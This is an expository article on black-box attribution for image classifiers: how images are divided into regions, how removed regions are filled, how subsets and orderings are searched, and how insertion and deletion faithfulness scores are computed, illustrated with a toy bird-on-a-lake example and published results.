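# Black-box attribution for image classifiers: selecting image regions and measuring faithfulness by insertion and deletion

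## What black-box attribution asks, and how a subset of regions answers it

Black-box attribution is a family of techniques for explaining an image classifier's output using only its outputs on altered copies of the image. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "bird" and 0.04 for "boat". These probabilities don't show which parts of the picture produced them. If a photograph of a bird on a lake gets 0.90 for "bird", that score may come from the bird or largely from the lake. Attribution methods try to distinguish such cases by assigning an importance to each part of the picture. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, list the usual reasons for wanting this, including failure analysis, the detection of spurious correlations and safety auditing.

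An explanation always concerns one class, the target class, which need not be the class with the highest probability. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the classifier ResNet50 a photograph of several sheep, in which it also detected a cow. Their method highlighted the white sheep when the target class was "sheep" and a black sheep when it was "cow". They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. The choice of target class matters most when the classifier is wrong. In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain misclassified photographs by finding the regions that support the correct class. The remaining regions, such as a dark background in one of their examples, may have caused the mistake.

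### What a method needs from the classifier

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) sorts attribution methods by the access they require. Gradient methods compute the derivative of the target class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as that pixel changes slightly. They need a differentiable classifier and the means to run the differentiation. A second family uses activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The best-known of these methods, Grad-CAM, takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them up. For ResNet50, this produces a 7 × 7 map, which Grad-CAM stretches to the size of the image. Both families are white-box because they need the network's internals, and Grad-CAM also needs a particular kind of architecture.

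A black-box method can only submit images to the classifier and read its outputs. Each forward pass on an altered image is a query, and a method's compute is measured in queries. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a short backward pass, while RISE, the black-box method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs roughly 8,000 queries for a single explanation, according to Fel.

Black-box methods are the only option when a company offers its classifier solely through a programming interface that accepts images and returns probabilities, and an outside auditor has no right to the weights. Researchers also use these methods on networks they could open, partly because the same procedure runs on any architecture without being rewritten, which was part of the case that Petsiuk and colleagues made for RISE. Another reason is that a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change around the original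 picture, while the person asking usually wants to know what would happen if a whole object, or the whole background, were absent. On these grounds, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that white-box maps do not directly measure the causal effect of a region on the output.

Papers in this literature use the term "black-box" somewhat loosely. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the 2024 paper, scores an altered image by comparing the feature vector that the network computes for it with a target vector, which can come from the weights of the classifier's last layer. An interface that returns only probabilities would not support this. In what follows, "output" means the probability of the target class.

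### Regions, fills and the response

To test whether part of a picture matters, one removes it and looks at the change in the output. Doing this pixel by pixel is hopeless, so the methods considered here first cut the image into n regions, each of which they keep or remove as a whole. Write V for the set of all n regions and S for any subset of it. The classifier still expects a complete picture, so something has to stand where the removed regions were. That something is the fill: black, grey, a blur, noise or generated content. Gu, Wang and colleagues write the altered image as

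x_S = m(S) · x + (1 − m(S)) · x₀

where x is the original image, x₀ is an image made entirely of fill, and m(S) is a mask equal to 1 on the pixels of S and 0 elsewhere, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The response G(S) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class on x_S. So G(V) is the probability on the untouched photograph, G(∅) is the probability on pure fill, and learning G(S) for one new subset costs one query.

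The definition of G includes the choice of fill. Replacing black with a blur can change every response except G(V), because every image except the full one contains some fill. Strictly, G(S) measures the classifier's response to S on a particular background, and reading it as "the support that S provides" is an interpretation.

An ordering ranks all n regions from most to least important, and its first t regions are its prefix of length t. Many methods instead produce a saliency map, which gives every pixel or region an importance value and is usually drawn as a heat map over the image. A saliency map can easily be converted into an ordering by averaging the map inside each region and sorting the regions by their averages. Converting an ordering into a saliency map takes an extra rule for assigning values, because an ordering records the regions' ranks but not how much they differ in importance.

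The running example uses an invented classifier and a photograph with three regions. The photograph shows a bird on a lake, and the target class is "bird". Regions A and B are two parts of the bird, and region C is water.

| Regions shown | Response G(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

Either half of the bird alone barely raises the response, but the two together raise it to 0.80. Water alone is weak evidence, as it might be for a classifier trained on many photographs of ducks.

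### Faithfulness and plausibility

This classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.30 on water alone, so a heat map that marks A and B but ignores the lake would misrepresent the classifier's evidence. The map would still look right to a person, because someone asked to mark the evidence for "bird" in this photograph would also outline A and B and ignore the lake.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The image literature has since adopted these terms. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case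 there, because nothing in it would lead the judge to doubt it.

They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not measure it either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the explainer highlighted words, and would do better at their task, although those words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

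For images, the usual plausibility test compares the saliency map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier has learned to recognise cars by the road under them, this test penalises a map that correctly highlights the road and rewards one that wrongly highlights the car. A 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which Fel reproduces, supports this concern. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer and recomputed the saliency maps. For some methods, the maps stayed coherent and attractive even when the whole network was random, so those methods may have been doing little more than tracing the contours in the photograph.

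Human expectations about which regions matter are still useful, but faithfulness comes first. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, compare the regions that an attribution method ranks highest with regions that people marked as proper evidence, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that the classifier gets the right answer by a shortcut. They call the human marks weak and possibly incomplete guidance. The comparison is informative only if the attribution is faithful, because a method that always highlighted the bird would never expose a classifier that relied on the lake.

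An explanation cannot be compared directly with the process inside the network, least of all in the black-box setting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and validation remains an open problem. For image regions, the standard proxy is intervention. *Less is More* (2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that the importance it assigns to regions agrees with their actual influence on the output. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it concerns inputs and outputs and does not cover the computation in between, but it allows faithfulness to be measured with queries. The insertion and deletion scores do this by adding or removing regions in order of importance and tracking the response. They treat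 faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, who argue that every explanation simplifies and would therefore fail a strict standard.

### Choosing among subsets

Jacovi and Goldberg note that using heat maps as explanations assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The toy classifier violates this assumption. Revealing B raises the response by 0.10 on an empty picture but by 0.70 when A is already visible, so no single number describes B's importance. The ranking of the regions also depends on how they are tested. When each region is shown alone, C produces the highest response. But removing C from the complete photograph lowers the response only from 0.90 to 0.80, while removing either A or B lowers it to 0.40.

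The 2025 *Less is More* informally describes such combinations as "1+1>2" and reports that real networks also have regions that duplicate each other's evidence or lower the response when added. The earlier version gives examples in which a few regions produce a higher probability than the complete image does. In the toy classifier, adding a region never lowers the response.

If a region's importance depends on which other regions are present, it makes sense to evaluate sets of regions directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues define the task as finding, among all subsets S with at most k regions, the one that maximises F(S), where F assigns a value to each subset. The simplest choice of F is the response G itself. For the toy classifier, the best subset is then C for k = 1, A and B for k = 2, and the whole photograph for k = 3.

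A variant sets a minimum response and minimises the number of regions. Shitole and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues summarise in the 2025 paper, looked for small sets of regions that keep at least 90 per cent of the response to the full image. In the toy example that means at least 0.81. The two halves of the bird together reach only 0.80, so the smallest qualifying set is the entire picture, including the lake. The threshold is a convention, and lowering it to 85 per cent would reduce the explanation to the bird alone.

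With an ordering of the regions, there is no need to choose one budget or threshold, because each prefix is an explanation of a different size. Ideally, every prefix would be the best subset of its size, but the toy classifier shows that this can be impossible. Its best single region is C and its best pair is A and B, so no ordering can have both as prefixes. *Where Not to Learn* defines the target ordering as the one that maximises the sum of F over all its prefixes. Under this definition, a weak first prefix is acceptable if it makes the later ones strong enough.

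Gu, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications, such as highlighting evidence or making a single intervention on the image, need only a compact set of fixed size, and that searching for a complete ordering can miss the best such set. An ordering is better when the reader wants to see how the response builds up, or when the result is evaluated with insertion and deletion scores, which require every prefix of the ordering.

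In both forms, each region is either shown or not, so n regions give 2^n subsets. Three regions give the eight rows of the table, and ten give 1,024, which is still feasible to test. Fifty regions give 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Testing them all at a thousand queries per second would take more than 35,000 years for one photograph and one target class. Fifty is an ordinary number of regions. The 2025 *Less is More* uses 49 by default, and in the initialization paper Gu and colleagues aimed to produce 64, which gives 16,384 times as many subsets as fifty.

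Even with a fixed budget of ten regions out of fifty, there are about 10 billion possible subsets, and querying them all would take roughly four months at the same rate. Fifty regions have far more orderings (about 3 × 10^64) than subsets (2^50), but evaluating every ordering takes no more queries than evaluating every subset, because each prefix of an ordering is one of those subsets.

The response to a large subset cannot generally be computed from the responses to smaller ones. In the toy classifier, adding the separate effects of A and B predicts 0.20 for the pair, but the true response is 0.80. If regions contributed independently, addition would work, and 51 queries would be enough for fifty regions: one for the pure fill and one for each region alone. Because regions can interact and there are too many subsets to query them all, practical methods query a small selection. Greedy search,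 for instance, grows a single subset one region at a time and never queries most of the possible combinations.

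## Dividing the image into regions and removing them

The way an image is divided limits how good an explanation made of whole regions can be, and a different division can change the explanation even when the classifier and photograph stay the same. In the photograph of the bird on the lake, the two halves of the bird are separate regions, and the strongest single region is the water, at 0.30. If the bird were one region, it would be the strongest, at 0.80. If one region instead covered the water and half of the bird, that region would give 0.40 and the other half of the bird 0.10, and no subset of regions could show the whole bird without the lake.

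### Patches, superpixels and segments

The simplest method is to lay an N × N grid over the image and treat each square patch as a region. This takes almost no computation, gives N² regions of equal area and works the same way on every photograph. But the grid ignores the image's content, so a patch at the edge of the bird also contains some of the lake. Patches are a natural choice for inputs without visible objects. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used them to explain audio classifiers that take spectrograms as input, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time.

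Superpixels are small connected regions of similar colour. The usual algorithm, SLIC (Achanta et al., 2012), starts with cluster centres on a regular grid. It assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that best matches it in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. A compactness setting balances position against colour. High values produce nearly square superpixels, while low values let the borders follow contours in the image. The SLICO variant adjusts the compactness for each superpixel automatically. Superpixels stay roughly equal in size, like patches, but are less likely to mix parts of an object with its background, such as a bird with the lake around it.

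SLIC can return fewer superpixels than the user requests, because its last step merges stray fragments into their neighbours. The number requested is therefore not always the n that determines how many queries a search makes. Gu and colleagues requested 50 superpixels per image for the classification tests in *PhaseWin*. A full greedy ordering of 50 regions tests 50 candidates, then 49, and so on, for 1,275 in all, or 2,550 queries at two per candidate. Their greedy search averaged only about 1,740 queries, which corresponds to 41 or 42 regions, so SLIC probably returned about that many.

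Segment Anything, a segmentation network that Meta released in 2023, outlines objects and their parts without a list of classes. Its segments are the easiest regions for a person to name, but they can overlap, as when one covers a bird and another covers its wing. Chen and colleagues separate each overlapping pair by cutting the shared area out of the larger segment. They then discard very small pieces and combine everything the network left unsegmented into one last region. The number of regions depends on the photograph, and the user cannot fix it in advance.

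### Grouping patches by an existing saliency map

The 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' method forms regions using a saliency map that another attribution method has already made for the same image and target class. It divides the image into an N × N grid of patches and shrinks the map to the same grid, so that each patch has one importance value. It then ranks the patches by importance and groups them in that order, with the top d patches forming the first region, the next d forming the second, and so on, until there are N²/d regions.

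The experiments on bird photographs used a 10 × 10 grid with d = 4 patches per region, which gives 25 regions. Those on faces used a 28 × 28 grid with d = 8, so 784 patches form 98 regions. The patches in a region don't have to be adjacent. A region might combine the bird's eye with part of its tail because both have similar values in the map.

The map determines much of the ordering before the search begins. Showing the 25 bird regions in the order they were formed reproduces the map's ranking, four patches at a time. The search can reorder these regions, but it cannot separate patches that the map has grouped.

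Chen and colleagues also ran their search on plain patches to see how much the saliency map contributes. The map comes from HSIC, a black-box method that hides parts of the image with random masks and measures how strongly the output depends on which parts are hidden. The table gives their results on 600 correctly classified photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, and on 2,000 faces from Celeb-A. Both scores are areas under the response curve, and a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score are better.

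| Ordering | Birds, insertion | Birds, deletion | Faces, insertion | Faces, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC map alone | 0.6843 | 0.0647 | 0.5692 | 0.1151 |
| Search over 7 × 7 patches | 0.6903 | 0.1061 | 0.5642 | 0.1493 |
| Search over 10 × 10 patches | 0.6159 | 0.1024 | 0.5459 | 0.1365 |
| Search over 14 × 14 patches | 0.5805 | 0.0853 | 0.5562 | 0.1284 |
| Search over patches grouped by the HSIC map | 0.7262 | 0.0613 | 0.5752 | 0.1054 |

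On birds, searching over the HSIC map's groups improves the insertion score by 0.0419 compared with using the map alone. The best search without the map, over 7 × 7 patches, improves it by only 0.0060, so about six-sevenths of the gain depends on the map. The deletion score depends on the map even more. Searching over 7 × 7 patches gives a deletion score of 0.1061, which is 64 per cent worse than using the map without a search. On faces, searching over any plain grid gives worse results than the map alone on both scores, so the search improves on the map only when it starts from the map's groups.

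These figures may overstate the map's contribution, because grouping also changes the number and size of the regions. On the same 10 × 10 grid, grouping the bird patches in fours raises the insertion score from 0.6159 to 0.7262, but part of that increase could come from searching over 25 larger regions instead of 100 small ones. A comparison with random groups of four would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

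The quality of the map matters too. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with six different maps, and the grouped search improved on each map in both scores. On birds, however, its insertion scores ranged from 0.6920 to 0.7262, and the lowest is hardly better than the 0.6903 from 7 × 7 patches with no map. On faces, four of the six maps led to lower insertion scores than the plain patches, and Grad-CAM was the worst, at 0.4927 against 0.5642 for the patches. I therefore think the main result is evidence for grouping by a good map, not for grouping in general.

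The advantage is also less clear when the classifier is wrong. On 400 misclassified bird images, with the correct species as the target class, plain 10 × 10 patches reached an average highest confidence of 0.5237, compared with 0.4513 for groups made from the HSIC map. Average highest confidence is the highest response reached by any prefix, averaged over the images. The groups still had the better insertion score, 0.1772 against 0.1519. The results may be split because a group of four scattered patches can mix evidence for the correct species with evidence against it.

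Making a black-box map also takes queries, which should be included in the total. HSIC used 500 per image in the 2025 experiments of Chen and colleagues and 1,536 in those of Gu and colleagues. At two queries per candidate, a full greedy ordering takes 650 queries for 25 groups and 2,450 for 49 patches. Grouping therefore takes fewer queries even with the 1,536-query map, for a total of 2,186. A gradient map takes much less computation, but using one makes the whole procedure white-box.

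In 2025, Chen and colleagues dropped the prior map, saying that their earlier method was weakened by its dependence on the map's quality. With 49 SLICO superpixels, the new version scored 0.7748 for insertion and 0.0560 for deletion on the bird photographs, better than the grouped patches on both. They also changed the search and reweighted their four-part objective, so the superpixels may explain only part of the improvement. The result still shows that a method can score well without a prior map.

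### How finely to cut

Finer regions can follow the evidence more closely, but the number of queries needed for a full greedy ordering grows with roughly the square of the number of regions. In the object-detection tests that Gu and colleagues report in *PhaseWin*, greedy search needed about 2,550 queries for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100. On the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, going from 50 to 100 regions raised its insertion score from 0.5195 to 0.5459 and left its deletion score at 0.0375.

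On correctly classified photographs, the return was smaller still. Chen and colleagues varied the number of SLICO superpixels while explaining ImageBind, a large model that handles images, text and sound:

| Regions | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.7463 | 0.1280 | 20 |
| 64 | 0.7506 | 0.1230 | 39 |
| 77 | 0.7532 | 0.1216 | 59 |
| 100 | 0.7492 | 0.1199 | 158 |

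Using 100 regions instead of 49 took almost eight times as long and raised insertion by 0.0029. Insertion rose more for misclassified images, from 0.4681 at 49 regions to 0.5144 at 100 and 0.5285 at 121. These images may contain more regions that work against the correct class, which a finer division can separate from the useful ones.

The earlier table shows that finer grids improved deletion scores but worsened insertion scores for plain patches on birds. In the spectrogram tests on ImageBind, going from an 8 × 8 to a 10 × 10 grid also improved deletion, from 0.0425 to 0.0329, and worsened insertion, from 0.4164 to 0.3899. A likely reason is that removing a few small patches can disrupt an object, while showing only a few small patches is not enough for the classifier to recognise it.

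The best number of regions also depends on the kind of image. When Chen and colleagues grouped bird patches by the HSIC map, the insertion score was 0.6343 with 98 regions and 0.7262 with 25. On faces, 98 regions gave the best deletion score, although 49 matched it on insertion. They suggest that fine division is unsuitable for birds because they appear in varying positions against complex backgrounds. The face photographs are aligned, so the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

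Their face experiments also show how much the scattering of a region matters. In three of the settings, the image has 98 regions of 128 pixels each, and only the size of the pieces differs:

| Composition of each region | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 128 single pixels | 0.5404 | 0.1258 |
| 8 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.5752 | 0.1054 |
| 2 patches of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.5703 | 0.1158 |

Single pixels do worst on both scores, presumably because scattered dots preserve none of the local detail that a face recogniser needs. So regions don't have to be contiguous, but their pieces have to be large enough to contain some of that detail.

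### When the division does not fit the classifier

A poor division can make a search fail even when the objective and the search procedure are sound. Chen and colleagues show this by changing only the division, from SLICO superpixels to segments from Segment Anything. For each image, they mark the first regions in the ordering as the explanation and report how much of the image those regions reveal.

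| Target class | SLICO | Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Green mamba | 55.9% | 29.2% |
| Mobile phone | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Ruddy turnstone | 26.4% | 83.6% |
| Australian kelpie | 25.9% | 52.4% |
| Marmot | 12.4% | 63.4% |

The explanation for "toaster" covers nearly the whole photograph when the regions are superpixels, but only about a twentieth of it when they are larger segments that follow the object's outline. The superpixels split the relevant evidence, so the classifier's response did not rise until many of them were visible together. The superpixel explanation therefore misleadingly suggests that the classifier relied on the entire scene.

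The last three images fail in the opposite way, because Segment Anything produced regions so large that they combined the animal with its surroundings or joined parts of the animal that affected the classifier differently. The search could not separate helpful from harmful content within a segment, so a segment that makes sense to a person can still be a bad unit for explaining a particular classifier.

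These six images illustrate the two failures but do not measure how common they are. Superpixels did better on average across 5,000 ImageNet photographs correctly classified by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. SLICO superpixels scored 0.7441 for insertion and 0.0926 for deletion, compared with 0.7151 and 0.1905 for Segment Anything. On misclassified photographs, Segment Anything had a higher average for highest confidence (0.7878 against 0.7583) but a lower insertion score (0.4151 against 0.4789).

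Chen and colleagues suggest limiting the area of segments, splitting oversized ones with SLICO, or using separate test images to choose a mixture of both kinds of region. If the response for a single photograph stays low until most of the image is visible, a simple check is to repeat the search with a different division. If a much smaller prefix then recovers the response, the first explanation was large because of the division, not because the response depended on the whole scene.

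### What replaces a removed region

Each common fill leaves behind some information about the region it replaces.

| Fill | Replacement | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One colour, usually black or grey | The outline of the region |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the image or of the region | A fainter outline and the average colour |
| Blur | A heavily smoothed copy | Broad colours, large shapes and their positions |
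| Noise | Random pixel values | The outline, plus a texture foreign to the photograph |
| Inpainting | New content from a generative model | Whatever the surroundings reveal about the missing part |

When removed regions are filled with a constant value, their outlines can still reveal what was there, especially if the regions closely follow objects. While a square patch leaves a square that reveals little about its former content, a segment that follows a bird's outline leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, and a classifier that relies on shape might still respond to it.

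A mean-colour fill makes the edges less noticeable, but if each region gets its own average colour, many small regions together form a coarse mosaic of the original picture. Blurring preserves even more of the picture. A blurred lake is still a blue area around a bird, so blurring region C might lower the response less than blacking it out would, making the lake seem less important than it is.

Filling a region with noise that is independent of the photograph erases the region's colours and texture, but the classifier's response may vary from one random pattern to the next. Averaging over ten patterns multiplies the number of queries by ten.

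Inpainting gives the most natural-looking result, but it can restore what was removed. If half of a bird remains visible, a generative model may well draw the other half again. The classifier's output would then barely change, and the removed half would appear unimportant even if the classifier depended on it. The explanation then reflects the generator's behaviour as well as the classifier's. Running the generator also adds computation that isn't included in a count of classifier queries.

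Even a constant fill needs an exact description. Chen and colleagues fill removed regions with zeros, as does the 2025 version. Many classifiers first normalise an image by subtracting the average colour of their training data. A zero inserted before that step is black, but one inserted after it is the average colour, usually close to grey.

Scores computed with different fills are not directly comparable, so each result needs a description of the fill that is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. For a constant colour, this means the colour and the stage at which it is applied; for a blur, its width; for noise, its distribution and the number of patterns; and for a generated fill, the name of the generative model. The two papers by Chen and colleagues compare patches, grouped patches, superpixels and segments using only zeros as the fill, and the ranking of these divisions could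 change with a blurred or inpainted fill.

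## Computing the insertion and deletion scores

Scoring an ordering of the regions takes a short series of queries once the regions and fill are chosen. The insertion score comes from adding regions to an image made entirely of fill, starting with the most important region, and the deletion score comes from removing them from the photograph in the same order.

The removal half is older. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, called it region perturbation. They reduced each saliency map to an ordering of 9 × 9 pixel squares, replaced the most relevant square with random colours, then the next, and recorded the classifier's score f after each replacement. Their summary was the average drop from the score on the untouched image:

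average drop = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], for k = 0 to L

where x₀ is the original image and x_k is the image after k replacements. They then averaged this over all the images, and a larger drop meant a better map. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, because they only wanted to know whether a map had found the most relevant places. They also scored random orderings for comparison. On SUN397, one of their three sets of photographs, maps made from gradients did worse than a random ordering.

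Three years later, Petsiuk and colleagues extended the removal curve until the whole image was removed, added a second curve for gradually restoring the image, and named the two scores deletion and insertion.

### The procedure

1. Rank the regions from most to least important.
2. Choose how much to change at each step. With regions, the usual step is one region.
3. For insertion, start from the fill. For deletion, start from the photograph.
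4. Add or remove the next region, query the classifier and record the probability of the target class. Repeat until no regions are left.
5. Plot the responses against the fraction of the image changed and take the area under the curve.

Write P_t for the first t regions of the ordering. If the regions have equal areas and the area is a plain average of the responses after each step, the scores are

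insertion = (1/n) · Σ G(P_t), for t = 1 to n

deletion = (1/n) · Σ G(V without P_t), for t = 1 to n

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) gives both formulas in this form, with single pixels in place of regions. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so people who score pixel maps usually change many at a time. Scoring regions takes far fewer queries. The two curves share their end points when they use the same fill, so computing both scores takes 2n queries for n regions, or 100 for fifty regions.

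Petsiuk and colleagues did not use the same fill for both. Their insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and their deletion curve sets pixels to zero. They were worried that sharp edges on a plain canvas would create false evidence: an oval patch revealed on grey might look like a balloon. Blurring makes this less likely, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. For deletion they rejected blurring because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the response would barely fall. (Their pseudocode for insertion records the response to the original image as the first point on the curve, which is presumably a misprint for the blurred one.)

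Later work often departs from these choices. Yoshikawa and Iwata use one background for both scores, such as the average colour of the training images. Among software toolkits, InterpretDL fills with mid-grey for both, and Xplique uses the constant 0.0 for deletion and, according to its documentation, for insertion too. The choice of fill affects rankings as well as absolute scores. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that any choice favours some attribution methods over others.

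### The scores of the toy classifier

The ordering A, B, C puts both halves of the bird before the lake. Adding the regions in turn gives responses of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90, so the insertion score is 1.80/3 = 0.600. Removing A leaves B and C, with a response of 0.40. Removing B as well leaves the lake, at 0.30, and removing the lake leaves only fill, at 0. The deletion score is 0.70/3 = 0.233.

The ordering C, A, B starts with the region that produces the highest response on its own. Its insertion responses are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, for a score of 0.533. Its deletion responses are 0.80, 0.10 and 0, for a score of 0.300. So the ordering A, B, C is better on both scores, even though C alone produces three times the response of A alone.

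These numbers depend on the rule used to compute the area. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so it includes the starting response and gives the two end points half weight. For A, B, C, the insertion area becomes (0/2 + 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.90/2)/3 = 0.450. InterpretDL uses a third rule, the average of n + 1 responses. For deletion, these include the response to the untouched photograph. For insertion on superpixels, they include that response twice, once after the last region is inserted and once for an extra final image.

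| Rule | A, B, C: insertion | A, B, C: deletion | C, A, B: insertion | C, A, B: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average after each step | 0.600 | 0.233 | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| Trapezoid rule | 0.450 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.450 |
| InterpretDL | 0.675 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.450 |

The two orderings rank the same way in every row, but scores from different rows should not be compared. For example, A, B, C has an insertion score of 0.450 by the trapezoid rule, and C, A, B has 0.533 by the plain average. Comparing these two scores would wrongly make A, B, C look worse.

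With n equal steps, the first two rules differ by (G(V) − G(∅))/(2n), with the trapezoid rule giving the lower insertion score and the higher deletion score. If the response still runs from 0 to 0.90, the difference is 0.150 for three regions, 0.045 for ten steps (Xplique's default) and 0.009 for fifty regions. When Petsiuk and colleagues scored explanations of ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE beat Grad-CAM by 0.050 on insertion (0.7267 against 0.6766) and by 0.016 on deletion (0.1076 against 0.1232). A difference in software settings can therefore change scores as much as a difference in method.

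Regions of unequal size add another choice. In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues define the insertion area with weights:

insertion = Σ (a_t/A) · G(P_t), for t = 1 to n

where a_t is the area of the t-th region and A is the area of the whole image. Suppose that the lake covers 60 per cent of the toy photograph and each half of the bird covers 20. The ordering A, B, C then scores 0.720 and C, A, B scores 0.440, so the gap grows from 0.067 to 0.280. Weighting by area rewards an ordering for reaching a high response with little of the image visible, while the plain average only counts regions.

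Some studies cited by Yoshikawa and Iwata also stop the curve early, after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels, on the grounds that a small part of the image often decides the classification. Stopping early can reverse a result. If the toy curves stop after one region, the order C, A, B wins on insertion by 0.30 to 0.10, because the second half of the bird has not yet appeared. According to Xplique's documentation, the number of steps and the cut-off "may drastically change the score".

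### Reversing an ordering

When both scores use the same fill, the deletion curve of an ordering is the insertion curve of the reversed ordering, read backwards. After t deletions, the image still shows the last n − t regions of the ordering. Those are also the first n − t regions of the reversed ordering, so the classifier receives exactly the same image in both cases:

deletion response of the ordering after t steps = insertion response of the reversed ordering after n − t steps

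For A, B, C, the deletion curve runs 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0. For C, B, A, the insertion curve runs 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90. By the trapezoid rule the two areas are equal, at 0.383. The plain averages differ by a constant, because one includes the full image and the other includes the pure fill:

deletion of the ordering = insertion of the reversed ordering − (G(V) − G(∅))/n

which gives 0.533 − 0.300 = 0.233.

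A low deletion score therefore means that the low-ranked regions produce little response without the top ones. Insertion instead tests whether the top regions suffice by themselves. The catalogue of evaluation measures maintained by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction, describing removal of the most relevant regions first as a test of whether they are necessary and adding them first as a test of whether they are sufficient.

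Redundant evidence shows why both scores are useful. Suppose a different photograph contains two birds and a lake, where either bird alone gives 0.90 and the lake gives nothing. The orderings "bird, bird, lake" and "bird, lake, bird" both have an insertion score of 0.900, since the first bird already produces the full response. Their deletion scores are 0.300 and 0.600. Only the deletion score reflects that the second ordering ranks a useless region above a useful one.

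The two scores can also prefer opposite orderings. A and B are interchangeable in the original toy photograph, so its six orderings produce only three pairs of scores:

| Ordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | 0.600 | 0.233 |
| C, A, B or C, B, A | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B or B, C, A | 0.467 | 0.167 |
| Average of all six | 0.533 | 0.233 |

The ordering A, C, B has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Removing half of the bird and then the lake leaves the classifier almost no evidence, but showing only those two regions also gives it little evidence. The last row gives the average scores for a random ordering. A, B, C beats that average on insertion but only equals it on deletion, and C, A, B only equals it on insertion. Without that row, 0.533 might look like evidence that C, A, B ranks the important regions first.

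Real saliency maps can show a similar split. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced HSIC, reports tests of the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with different grid sizes. It links sharper maps to better deletion scores and coarser, more spread-out maps to better insertion scores, because spreading the importance brings in useful secondary evidence early. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does well on insertion and HSIC on deletion. It recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts near the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image that may be unfamiliar to the classifier. That advantage applies only to the early steps, since a complete deletion curve ends at the same black image.

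To get a single number, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness. By the trapezoid rule, the toy ordering A, B, C scores 0.067; A, C, B scores 0; and C, A, B scores −0.067. The average over all six orderings is exactly zero. A random ordering is as likely as its reverse, so the reversal identity makes the expected insertion and deletion areas equal. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) proves an equivalent result, which holds even when the inputs interact. The difference has a natural zero point that neither score has alone, but it does not show which of the two is responsible for a good or bad value.

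None of this holds exactly for the scores as Petsiuk and colleagues defined them. Their insertion starts from a blurred image, while their deletion sets pixels to zero, so the two curves come from different response functions and reversing the ordering no longer turns one curve into the other.

### What the scores leave out

Both scores use only the order of the regions. A map that gives A, B and C values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 scores the same as one that gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.001, although the first gives the halves of the bird about equal importance and the second gives almost all of it to A. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by rescaling the values of a real map. The resulting heat maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had identical scores.

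They also proposed checking the importance values, by correlating each region's value with the change in response when that region is inserted or deleted. On bird photographs classified by ResNet50, RISE reached a correlation of 0.57 for deletion, and the other four methods that work on an existing network reached 0.32 to 0.36. For insertion, all five correlations were slightly negative, between −0.04 and −0.12. These negative values may reflect interactions between regions as much as the quality of the maps. In the toy classifier, inserting A adds 0.10 and then inserting B adds 0.70, so a map that correctly gave the two halves of the bird equal importance would match those changes poorly.

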